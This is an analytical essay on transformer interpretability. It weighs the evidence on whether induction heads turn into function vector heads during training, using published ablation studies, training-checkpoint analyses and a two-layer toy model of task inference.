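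They favour the conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, mainly because individual heads lose their high induction scores as their FV scores rise, and no heads change in the opposite direction. They also cite their results on whole groups of heads. FV heads appear later in training and in deeper layers than induction heads, and few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads form. Once large models are fully trained, they hardly need induction heads with low FV scores for few-shot tasks.

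Most of these findings would also hold if induction heads and FV heads were unrelated. A complex mechanism would still appear late in training and in deep layers, and trained models would still rely on it for few-shot tasks. Only the way individual heads change during training connects the two mechanisms, and the combination conjecture also explains those changes.

The FV heads that didn't have a high induction score at any of the eight checkpoints are the main problem for the early-version conjecture, as the authors acknowledge. A few of them might have had a brief induction phase between checkpoints. It's also possible that a model's first FV heads develop from induction heads and that later ones form directly.

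Yin and Steinhardt cite their ablations as evidence against the combination conjecture. Removing FV heads badly hurt few-shot accuracy even when the researchers kept any that were also top induction heads. If FV heads depended on induction for their effect, the ones that do little induction should matter less.

I don't think this objection is as strong as it looks.

They excluded only heads in the top 2 per cent by induction score, but in most models FV heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, so most of the heads they removed may still have been doing some induction. The combination conjecture also predicts that a head's induction score will fall while it continues to copy, so a low score isn't proof that the head has stopped copying.

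One proposed experiment is to remove induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues later did something close to this by training models with copying suppressed. Such experiments test whether copying helps the model as a whole. Testing whether a head still copies after it changes from an induction head to an FV head requires measuring what the head writes as well as where it attends.

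### How a copying head could come to encode a task

In the antonym prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", an ordinary induction head at the last colon attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, which are "cold", "short" and "late". Exact matching therefore already leads it to the example answers, where FV heads also attend. But the induction head copies those answers, raising their probability, when the right answer is "small".

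To encode the task, the head would need to write what the answers have in common. By the middle layers, the vector at "cold" can hold more than the word itself. An earlier head may have added a record of "hot", and the model may have registered that the two are opposites. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector at the *j*-th answer is $r + e_j$, where *r* is the relation that all the examples share and $e_j$ is specific to that word. A head that divides its attention equally among *n* answers then writes

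$$h = W_O W_V \left( r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j \right)$$

The word-specific parts point in different directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. If they are unrelated and equally long, their average is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as each one, or roughly a third as long with ten examples. The relation *r* is the same in every term, so averaging does not shrink it. A copying head could therefore pass on some task information before its weights changed. Training could then gradually adjust $W_O W_V$ so that the head wrote more of *r* and less of each $e_j$, which would fit the gradual rise in FV scores.

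The head could also change what it attends to, from tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token to something broader, such as the answers in the examples. It would then find the answers even if the punctuation varied. Its induction score would fall, because that score is measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no worked examples.

If this account is right, induction heads that form early in training should convert more often in deeper layers than in shallower ones, because a head can't change layers and can only pass on a relation that earlier layers have already worked out. FV heads are slightly deeper than induction heads, which fits this prediction but also fits an account in which no heads convert.

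### Induction that carries something other than a token

Heads in fully trained models can work in roughly this way. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the pattern calls for 7. In Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, they found a circuit with the same structure as an induction circuit. At each wrong answer, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model had been about to give the ordinary sum. The researchers think these heads record the difference between the two answers. At the last equals sign, heads in later layers attend to the earlier answers and write "add one" instead of copying a number.

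With 16 examples, the model got 86 per cent of these problems right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of the later heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The "add one" function was also divided among the heads. For example, one head raised the probability of the next number up, and another lowered the probability of the number in the question.

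This is good evidence that the structure of an induction circuit can carry a function, but not that the FV heads in other studies work the same way. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the heads that Ye and colleagues found were in layers 29 to 31, while the FV heads that Todd and colleagues found were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that their heads are a special case of the FV mechanism, and that models use this special case when a task has a late second step.

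The symbolic induction heads in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* are closer to ordinary FV heads. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 prompts with two examples of a pattern of random tokens, either ABA or ABB, followed by an incomplete third. They paired the prompts so that the same token had role A in one and role B in the other. They then inserted a head's output from one prompt into the other and checked whether the model's answer switched to the token with the other role. The heads that caused this switch attended mainly to the last item of each example, much as a converted head would attend to the answers.

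Across all heads, the score on this test correlated at 0.82 with the FV score and only 0.13 with the induction score. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads mostly reflected a token's role but also kept some information about which token it was, as expected if the heads had only partly shifted from copying tokens to writing something more abstract.

However, the 0.82 partly reflects the method. The researchers calculated FV scores on the same two patterns, not on a broad set of tasks, and both scores measure the effect of replacing a head's output at the end of the prompt. They also studied only the finished model, so a low correlation with the induction score can't distinguish heads that stopped doing induction from heads that never did it.

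There may also be an intermediate stage between copying one answer and encoding a task. Yang, Cho and Inoue, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate two things a model must do in a classification task. It must recognise which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and learn which label goes with which text. The recognition heads attend to the labels in the examples and overlap considerably with induction heads. The heads that match labels to texts attend to the query and overlap little with the recognition heads.

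An induction head could plausibly turn into a recognition head, since promoting every label in the prompt is similar to copying one of them. But this change alone probably wouldn't give it a high FV score. A prompt with shuffled labels still shows which labels are possible, so a head that supplied only this information would add little. To score highly, the head would also have to convey how the questions and answers are related.

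### Copying heads that come to copy whole words

Early copying heads may also develop into something other than FV heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, "waxwing" may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head attends to the next token and copies it, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store its meaning.

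Feucht and colleagues identified token-copying and concept-copying heads by their effect on the model's predictions. They took a head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. The head got a high token-copying score if this raised the probability of the next random token, and a high concept-copying score if it raised the probability of a word's second token before the first had appeared.

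Feucht and colleagues tracked these scores through training in two models with about 7 billion parameters. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, some of the top concept induction heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. Because these scores depend on what a head writes, this is more direct evidence of a change in function than a fall in the induction score. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, the family in which Yin and Steinhardt saw heads convert. Feucht and colleagues suggest that copying tokens and copying concepts may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models they studied were trained on at least 2 trillion.

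In translation, inserting concept induction heads' outputs from another prompt can change the meaning of the word the model produces, while inserting FV heads' outputs can change its language. When the researchers took concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, Llama 2 gave the Chinese for "child". When they inserted FV heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model translated the German word into English. The FV head intervention didn't work for every pair of languages. For example, it failed to switch Chinese output to Italian.

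Concept heads mainly carry the meaning the model should express, while FV heads carry the task it should perform on that meaning. The separation isn't complete, because concept-head and FV-head scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models that Feucht and colleagues studied, and each Llama model has one head that ranks first on both. Still, an early copying head that becomes more abstract has not necessarily become an FV head.

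Comparing converted heads' token-copying scores early in training and at the end would also be a good way to test the two conjectures about conversion. If the scores had fallen to almost zero, the heads would have stopped copying, as the early-version conjecture predicts. If the heads still copied when a prompt contained a repeated sequence, the combination conjecture would be more plausible.

### The problem with tracing heads backward

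Yin and Steinhardt picked heads by their scores at the end of training and then looked at their earlier scores. This can show how many FV heads started as induction heads, but it can't show how many early induction heads became FV heads. Let *E* mean that a head had a high induction score early on, and *F* that it finished as an FV head. The two shares are related by Bayes' rule:

$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E)}$$

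Suppose that a model finishes training with 20 FV heads, and that 10 of them had high induction scores early on (these numbers are invented). Those 10 would be 40 per cent of the early induction heads if the whole model had 25 of them, but only 10 per cent if it had 100. The plots of the 20 FV heads would look the same in both cases, so they can't show what fraction of the early induction heads converted.

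The plots leave out heads that finished in neither group, about 980 in a model of this size. Some of these may have acted as induction heads early in training and later become concept induction heads, attention sinks (heads that put most of their attention on the first token), or duplicate-token heads (heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token). If most early induction heads ended up in such roles, only a minority would have become FV heads, even if many FV heads began as induction heads.

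Backward tracing also needs a comparison group. Induction heads and FV heads both tend to be in or near the middle layers, so a head there might be more likely to have a high early induction score whether or not it later becomes an FV head. Half of the FV heads in the invented example had high early scores, which would be striking if only 5 per cent of the other heads in the same layers did, but not if 40 per cent did.

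*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also traces heads backward from their final scores. One of its models grew from four layers to 36 during training, as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers and then trained the copies separately. Six of the model's 12 final FV heads descend from two heads in the original four layers. If those two had been induction heads early on, counting their descendants as six separate conversions would overstate the evidence.

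But these models could also help us study conversion. Copies of the same head begin with identical weights, so any differences between them must come from their new positions and later training. Following every copy of an early induction head, including those that end with low scores, would show how often the same starting point leads to an FV head.

For ordinary models, a forward count would work like this:

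1. Choose an early checkpoint, such as step 2,000 in Pythia, and a cutoff for the induction score before looking at any final scores.
2. List every head above the cutoff, and record its FV, induction, token-copying and concept-copying scores at the end of training.
3. Do the same for heads in the same layers that were below the cutoff.
4. Repeat this with other cutoffs, and in models trained from different random starting weights, since one model has few FV heads.

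The basic count would take fairly little compute. Most of it would go to the FV scores, because each head needs its own run on each of 3,700 prompts, or about 3.8 million runs for a model with 1,024 heads. But the count needs FV scores only at the final checkpoint, and the code that Yin and Steinhardt released can calculate both FV and induction scores at any checkpoint. Yin and Steinhardt may not need new runs, since they already had to score every head to rank them at each of their eight checkpoints.

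If early induction heads became FV heads several times as often as other heads in the same layers, that would be good evidence that an early copying role makes a head more likely to take on task inference. If the rates were about the same, the share of FV heads that started as induction heads would mostly reflect how common induction heads were in those layers early in training.

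## What else becomes of early induction heads

A head whose induction score falls can be turning into something other than a function vector (FV) head. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested every head for induction at successive checkpoints of three models, rather than picking heads at the end of training and tracing them backward. In two of the models, three of the five earliest induction heads no longer passed the test at the end. Some had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, and others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token.

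This is close to following early induction heads through training and counting how many become function vector (FV) heads. But Xu did not measure FV scores, so the results neither confirm nor refute that induction heads become FV heads.

### The selectivity screen

The three models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads and the other two have 256 each. Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints per model.

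The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, and later a second A, so the induction target is B. A head's selectivity is the attention it gives to the target, divided by what the target would get if the head spread its attention evenly:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{A_{\text{target}}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *k* is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, an even spread gives each position about 1/255 of the attention. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50, meaning that at least about 50/255, or 20 per cent, of its attention goes to B.

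This formula can't produce values above 255, but Xu reports a selectivity of 585 for one head's attention to the first token. Xu probably divided instead by the head's average attention to the other positions. The threshold would then be closer to 16 per cent, which makes little practical difference.

Xu chose the 50-fold threshold in a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), by removing heads from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Removing the 11 heads above 50-fold reduced accuracy on the test from 3.7 per cent to zero, while removing only the eight above 100-fold reduced it to 0.1 per cent. The threshold is well above the noise. When Xu measured attention to random positions instead of the target in Pythia 1B, 99 per cent of the values were below about 2 at every checkpoint tested.

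The 50-fold threshold misses some heads that contribute to induction. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above 50-fold reduced accuracy from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent, but accuracy fell to zero only after all 11 heads above 10-fold were removed. A head can therefore drop below the threshold and still do some induction.

### When induction appears

In Xu's main analysis, the first heads pass the threshold at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. In OLMoE, they have already passed it by the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. These figures are upper limits on when the first heads pass the threshold, and some are loose.

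The Pythia date depends on which checkpoints Xu used, since the main analysis has none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. For the noise measurements, Xu also tested step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens, where the best head already had a selectivity of 125. Induction must therefore have appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's timeline.

The OLMo date is less certain. In one of Xu's tables, a head from the final circuit is above the threshold at 2 billion tokens, and another table gives 23 billion as the point when three heads are above it. OLMo trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, in sequences of 4,096. For these settings, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about 0.7 billion tokens, before the first public checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their analysis because they expected its checkpoints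 to start too late.

### Which heads stay and which leave

To compare the first induction circuit with the final one, Xu used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

In Pythia, for example, five heads pass the threshold at 6 billion tokens and three pass it at the end of training, with two heads in both sets. That makes six different heads, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with no heads in common to 1 for identical sets.

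| Model | Early induction heads | Final induction heads | In both | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

The three models have similar Jaccard overlaps, but early heads stopped doing induction in only two of them. OLMo kept its one early induction head and gained two more. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their five, so 40 per cent stayed. This share is more useful here than the Jaccard overlap, which also changes when a model gains new induction heads.

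Some of the changes are too large to come from heads hovering around the threshold. OLMoE's two strongest early heads were 7.15 (layer 7, head 15) and 6.1, with selectivities of 165 and 156. By the end of training, these had fallen to 3 and 1, while head 9.8 had risen from 25 to 165. In Pythia, head 7.0 was absent from the early circuit and finished at 113, and in OLMo, head 12.8 rose from 1 to 56.

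The loss of early induction heads is less clear-cut in Pythia. Head 5.7 started at 164, almost level with the strongest head in the model, and fell only to around the threshold. It still attended to the induction target far more than a typical head did.

Other researchers have found that heads change roles while the model's abilities stay the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows a head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that learned to copy the right name in sentences about two people. The head acquired this role at 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task. Şahin and colleagues saw many induction heads peak early and then decline in an ordinary training run of a 1-billion-parameter model.

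*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports even faster turnover in OLMo 7B among heads that help the model recall particular facts. The sets of heads at the last two checkpoints overlapped by 0.2. But such a low overlap between neighbouring checkpoints may partly reflect noise in how the heads were chosen.

In models that grow deeper during training, most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training are copies of early ones, according to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*.

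### Attention sinks and duplicate-token heads

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. In trained models, many such heads attend to the first token, whatever it is. All three of the early induction heads that Pythia lost ended up attending to the first token, with selectivities of 83 to 184 for it.

Two of the three early induction heads that OLMoE lost became duplicate-token heads. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", while a duplicate-token head attends to the first "cat". The target moves by only one position, but the induction score falls to almost zero.

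To test whether the heads still mattered for induction, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the same test. As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers, using four to eight random choices.

| Heads removed | What they became | Change at first induction checkpoint (points) | Change at end of training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three early heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
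| OLMoE, early heads that faded | Both kinds | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, head 6.1 alone | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, head 10.2 alone | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |

The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for induction: removing them had about the same effect as removing random heads. But removing head 6.1 lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, almost two-thirds of its final 4.8 per cent, even though the head's selectivity for induction had fallen from 156 to 1.

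Xu explains this by arguing that finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction, so these heads changed roles within the same circuit. Head 3.15 in OLMoE supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed selectivity for induction, but removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

The standard induction circuit doesn't need a duplicate-token head, however, because the induction head finds its target using what a previous-token head wrote there. Perhaps a duplicate-token head passes on the position of the first "cat", and a head in a later layer then attends to the token after it. Xu did not trace how the information flows, so this is a guess.

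Some independent evidence suggests that duplicate-token heads support copying. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 favours the repeated label in prompts where labels recur. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads reversed this preference at the earliest checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens. But this doesn't show that any of those heads started as induction heads. Among Xu's models, only OLMoE had heads that changed from induction heads to duplicate-token heads, so it's unclear how common this change is.

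### How noisy are the ablations?

The ablation results from early and late in training can't be compared directly, because the models' final accuracy on Xu's test was so low. The fully trained models predicted B correctly only 1 to 4.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because one repeated token is weak evidence that a sequence is about to repeat. At the end of training, removing a group of heads can't lower Pythia's accuracy by more than 4.05 points, however important the heads are. Accuracy must have been above 10 per cent at the early checkpoints, since removing a few heads then lowered it by more than 10 points.

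Random ablations can also have surprisingly large effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed random heads from the layers of Pythia 1B that contain its wider induction circuit. Accuracy rose from 4 to 36 per cent in one case and ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 per cent in eight others. Xu couldn't find the reason. The repeated controls reduce this problem for the results on fading heads, and the gap between −3.1 and about zero in OLMoE is probably real, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

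Each of the three models also comes from a single training run. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to recall a code word, the set of heads that did the task differed from run to run. Another run of Pythia or OLMoE would probably have different early induction heads, and those heads might later take on different roles.

### A sink on random tokens may still read worked examples

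These results weaken one part of the case for head conversion, the fall in induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt cite. Induction scores also fall in heads that become sinks or duplicate-token heads, so only the rise in the FV score shows that a head has begun to encode tasks.

The duplicate-token heads also show that a head can contribute to copying despite a very low induction score, so we can't use a low score to decide between the two conjectures about conversion.

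A head that became a sink in Xu's test could still be an FV head. FV heads attend mostly to the answers in worked examples, and Xu's random sequences contain no examples, so an FV head might attend to the first token instead, as a sink does. Removing it would have no effect on induction, but it could still be essential for few-shot tasks.

Induction heads can look like attention sinks on generic text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they attend almost entirely to the first token there, but that their attention to the induction target reaches 84 to 93 per cent on repeated random sequences. One head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model does both at once, with a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. Removing it alone halves induction accuracy.

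Attending to the right place also does not prove that a head is useful. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu gave Pythia 1B sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points.

Most heads in Pythia become sinks during training. The share that are sinks on Xu's test grows from 11 per cent at 6 billion tokens to 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end. Three out of five early induction heads become sinks, about the same proportion, so there's no sign that they were especially likely to do so. FV scores start to rise at about 34 billion tokens, in the middle of this growth, so timing can't show which change caused a head's induction score to fall.

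Sinks grow differently in the other models. In OLMo, the share jumps from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, while in OLMoE it rises gradually. Xu attributes this difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, assuming that both models were trained on the same DCLM dataset. But AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists Dolma 1.7 as OLMo's training data, so the difference might be due to the data.

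### Measuring both scores on the same heads

Xu studied Pythia 1B, as did Yin and Steinhardt, so it should be fairly easy to combine their measurements. The model is also a good choice, since Yin and Steinhardt found that its strongest FV heads score much higher than those in most of the other models, perhaps because each of its heads is unusually large.

The two papers' results may not be comparable head by head. Yin and Steinhardt used the version of Pythia 1B trained on data with duplicates removed, and Xu specifies only "Pythia 1B", which may be the other version. The two versions come from separate training runs, so head 5.7 in one has no particular connection to head 5.7 in the other. Comparing individual heads would require running both tests on the same version.

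Finding one early induction head among the top 2 per cent of heads by FV score wouldn't prove much. The top 2 per cent is only about three of this model's 128 heads, and three heads picked at random would have an 11 per cent chance of including at least one of the five early induction heads. The chance of including two or more would be about 0.4 per cent. Both figures would be higher if FV heads and early induction heads tend to be in the same layers.

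Another useful test would be to remove the three heads that became sinks and measure few-shot accuracy instead of induction. If accuracy dropped sharply, the heads would have taken on a role that Xu's test couldn't detect. If it didn't change, their induction scores probably fell for reasons unrelated to task inference.

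## Three phases of learning to infer a task in a two-layer transformer

A language model learns many things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether its task inference grew out of copying or only came later. A small network trained on one artificial problem is easier to follow. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed a problem that a network can solve reliably only by inferring a task, and tracked the network's attention during training. The network went through three stages, none of which was copying, though the last shares a step with the induction circuit.

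### A problem that copying can't solve

Each training sequence has four examples followed by a query:

$$x_1, \ell_1, x_2, \ell_2, x_3, \ell_3, x_4, \ell_4, x_q, ?$$

Each *x* is an item from one of 64 classes, and each *ℓ* is one of 32 labels. Each of the three tasks is a fixed, random assignment of labels to classes. The examples in a sequence all follow the same task, and the network must give the query's label under that task.

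In words, a prompt might be "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Japan:", where the three possible tasks are to give a country's capital, currency or language. The query's class never appears among the examples, so the network can't look up the answer there. It has to memorise all three assignments during training and then infer from the examples which one applies.

The network has two attention layers with one head each. A small classifier then turns the vector at the query's position into a label.

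The same setup becomes a copying problem when there is only one task and the query's class is always among the examples. In this case, Minegishi and colleagues found that the model formed an ordinary induction head and its accuracy rose in one jump. The first layer attended from each label to the item before it, and the second attended from the query to the label of the matching item.

This copying problem comes from Reddy's *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (2024), which found a slow phase before the jump. With eight examples and 32 possible labels, the network first learned to pick any label in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The network doesn't need this step to form an induction head. When Reddy built a simplified model of the induction head and removed its ability to favour labels over items, the jump still happened.

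### Three circuits, one after another

With three tasks and no copying, accuracy rose in three jumps with plateaus between them. Each jump coincided with a new attention pattern:

| Stage | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| Reading only the labels | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
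| Binding each pair | Each label attends to its own item | Query attends to the labels | 100% |

In the first stage, the network has memorised the three labels that each class can have, but it ignores the examples and guesses among them. In the word version, it would answer "Japan" with "Tokyo", "yen" or "Japanese" at random. Its guesses should be right a third of the time, or slightly more often because two tasks occasionally give a class the same label.

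In the second phase, the network uses the labels in the context but not which items they belong to. This still helps it infer the task, since some sets of labels are more likely under one task than another.

In the third stage, the first layer writes each item into the vector at its label, so that position holds the whole pair. The second layer then reads these positions. A pair is much more informative than a label alone. If each task assigns the 32 labels at random, a wrong task has a 1 in 32 chance of matching any one pair, so the four pairs almost always identify the task.

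Minegishi and colleagues measured these patterns with three scores, which they calculated separately for each layer. As before, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. The labels are at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query is at position 9.

$$\text{self-attention} = A_{9,9}$$

$$\text{label attention} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{9,\,2k}$$

$$\text{pair binding} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{2k,\,2k-1}$$

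The paper calls the first and third "bigram" and "chunk example". It describes pair binding as attention from item to label, but in the formula each label attends to its item. The formula must be right, because the item comes before the label and a position can't attend to later ones.

These scores show when the patterns change more reliably than how strong they are. A head that spread its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to would score 0.11 for self-attention, 0.44 for label attention and 0.26 for pair binding. In a workshop version of the paper, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), the axes for label attention and pair binding have marks only up to 0.4 and 0.3, so those two final scores can't be far above what an even spread would give.

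An experiment that restricted the network's attention from the start of training provides better evidence that it relies on these patterns. Networks that could use only the first or second stage's pattern reached that stage's accuracy but did not improve further.

### How much the labels alone reveal

To explain the second stage, Minegishi and colleagues calculated how often the labels determine the answer in a simpler case with two tasks, *K* classes and *K* labels. Each task gives every class a different label, and the two tasks never give the same class the same label. The four examples and the query in a sequence all belong to different classes.

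Suppose that the query's label is $L_1$ under the task in use and $L_2$ under the other task. A network that has memorised both tasks but ignores the context has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If it sees $L_2$ among the examples, however, it can rule $L_2$ out, because that label already belongs to another class. The paper gives the probability that this happens as

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}}$$

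The denominator counts the ways to choose four example classes from the *K* − 1 that aren't the query's. The numerator counts the choices that also avoid the one class labelled $L_2$. The ratio simplifies to (*K* − 5)/(*K* − 1), so

$$p = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

This also follows directly from the task in use, because exactly one of the *K* − 1 other classes has the label $L_2$, and four of those classes appear as examples. $L_1$ can never appear in the context, since it belongs only to the query's class. The paper's derivation refers to either label appearing there, but this doesn't affect the result.

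The network is always right when $L_2$ appears and right half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

With eight classes, *p* is 4/7 and accuracy is 78.6 per cent. Accuracy falls to 63.3 per cent with 16 classes and 56.5 per cent with 32. Networks restricted to the label-reading pattern came very close to all three figures. No strategy that uses only the query and the set of labels could do better, because the labels are equally likely under both tasks when $L_2$ is absent.

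In this simpler case, the label-reading circuit rules out a label because it appeared in the context, which is almost the opposite of copying.

The formula doesn't explain the 75 per cent accuracy in the main experiment, which has three tasks and 64 classes sharing 32 labels. This is probably because the tasks use some labels more often than others. If labels are assigned independently at random, each task leaves about 13 per cent of them unused. Four labels then have about a 43 per cent chance of including one that a given wrong task never uses, which rules that task out. Comparing how often each task uses the remaining labels could plausibly bring accuracy to around 75 per cent.

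This would also explain why the second stage disappeared in networks trained with 128 or 256 classes. With that many classes, more classes share each label in every task, so a label gives less information about which task is in use.

In natural tasks, the labels often reveal much more about the task, as "Paris" and "Madrid" suggest capitals even without the countries. Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples and found that accuracy on these sequences rose when the label-reading circuit formed. They suggest that similar circuits explain why large language models still benefit from examples with random labels.

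### Which stages does the network need?

The network can reach the third stage without going through the first two, although the three look like steps that build on each other. When the researchers restricted attention to the final pattern from the start, accuracy rose to 100 per cent in one jump.

Changes to the training data also removed stages:

- With 32 classes instead of 64, the network tended to skip the first stage and start by reading labels.
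- With 128 or 256 classes, it went straight from ignoring the context to binding pairs.
- With as much random variation within a class as between classes, which makes items hard to memorise, it skipped both early stages.
- With 16 or more examples per sequence, it also reached 100 per cent in a single jump.

The early circuits seem to form because they are easy to learn and reduce the loss for a while. Induction heads in language models could form before function vector (FV) heads for the same reason.

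Copying never gives the right answer in the main experiment, which makes the absence of a copying stage less surprising. Still, the network learned to infer which of three tasks applies without first learning to copy, so copying does not seem to be required, at least for choosing among a few memorised tasks. The result provides little evidence about whether copying would have helped.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of both problems, in which only some sequences included the query's class among the examples. As the share of these sequences grew, accuracy rose more smoothly and the stages became harder to distinguish. In other runs, a quarter of the sequences included the query's class, and repeating it more often within those sequences tended to make the network skip the first stage.

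These results don't show whether copying helped the network infer tasks. Overall accuracy will rise sooner if some sequences are easier, even if the network gets no better at the others. The network may not have learned to copy at all, since it could also answer the easier sequences by inferring the task. A better test would measure accuracy only on sequences without the query's class, and count how many of them the network must train on to reach, say, 90 per cent. If it needed fewer when the training data also included sequences that can be answered by copying, that would be good evidence that copying helps.

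### Smooth accuracy can hide abrupt changes

With two heads in each layer instead of one, accuracy rose smoothly, without clear plateaus, but the attention scores still changed abruptly. One head in each layer kept attending from the query to itself, as in the first stage. The other pair of heads attended to labels at around step 30,000 and later formed the pair-binding circuit. In a network with four heads per layer, two ended up ignoring the context and two bound pairs.

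The smooth curves for few-shot accuracy and FV scores in Pythia could likewise hide abrupt changes in individual heads.

The number of heads also affects whether heads have to change roles. When each layer has one head, a new circuit can form only if that head gives up its old role. In the two-head network, one pair of heads kept the old role while the other changed. Language models have hundreds of heads, so a shortage of heads is unlikely to force an induction head to become an FV head.

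The final circuit also formed in deeper networks and in a standard transformer with feedforward layers. In networks with three to five attention layers, it occupied the first two.

### The step that task inference shares with induction

In the first layer, both the pair-binding circuit and the induction circuit attend from each label to the item before it. In the second layer, an induction head finds the one item that matches the query and copies its label, while the pair-binding circuit uses all the pairs to infer the task. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the shared first layer "implies that even a simple copy task contributes" to task inference.

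That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments, because two circuits can share a part without either one helping the other form.

In language models, previous-token heads are useful even without induction, so task inference could rely on them even if the model never learned to copy.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a similar overlap in a problem where copying does help. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which a table sets the probability that each symbol follows the current one. The network can predict the next symbol with an induction circuit. It can also memorise the training tables and work out which one produced the sequence, which is a form of task inference.

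Both circuits use the first layer to attend to the previous symbol. In the second layer, the induction circuit matches the current symbol to earlier copies of it, while the task-inference circuit averages over the whole sequence to form a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with the task vector from a sequence generated by another table, the network's predictions followed the other table.

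Which circuits formed, and in what order, depended on the number of tables. With fewer than about 94, the network learned to recognise the tables and never formed an induction circuit. With somewhat more, the induction circuit formed first and the task-inference circuit later replaced it. This threshold rose about tenfold when the researchers sped up memorisation by telling the network which table was in use. Whether the induction circuit forms first therefore seems to depend on which circuit the network can learn faster.

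Minegishi and colleagues also found evidence of pair binding in a large language model, GPT-2 XL. They gave it two labelled film reviews and a third to label. Attention from the labels to their reviews was strongest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in later ones. But they averaged attention over all the heads in each layer, and an induction circuit would produce much the same pattern.

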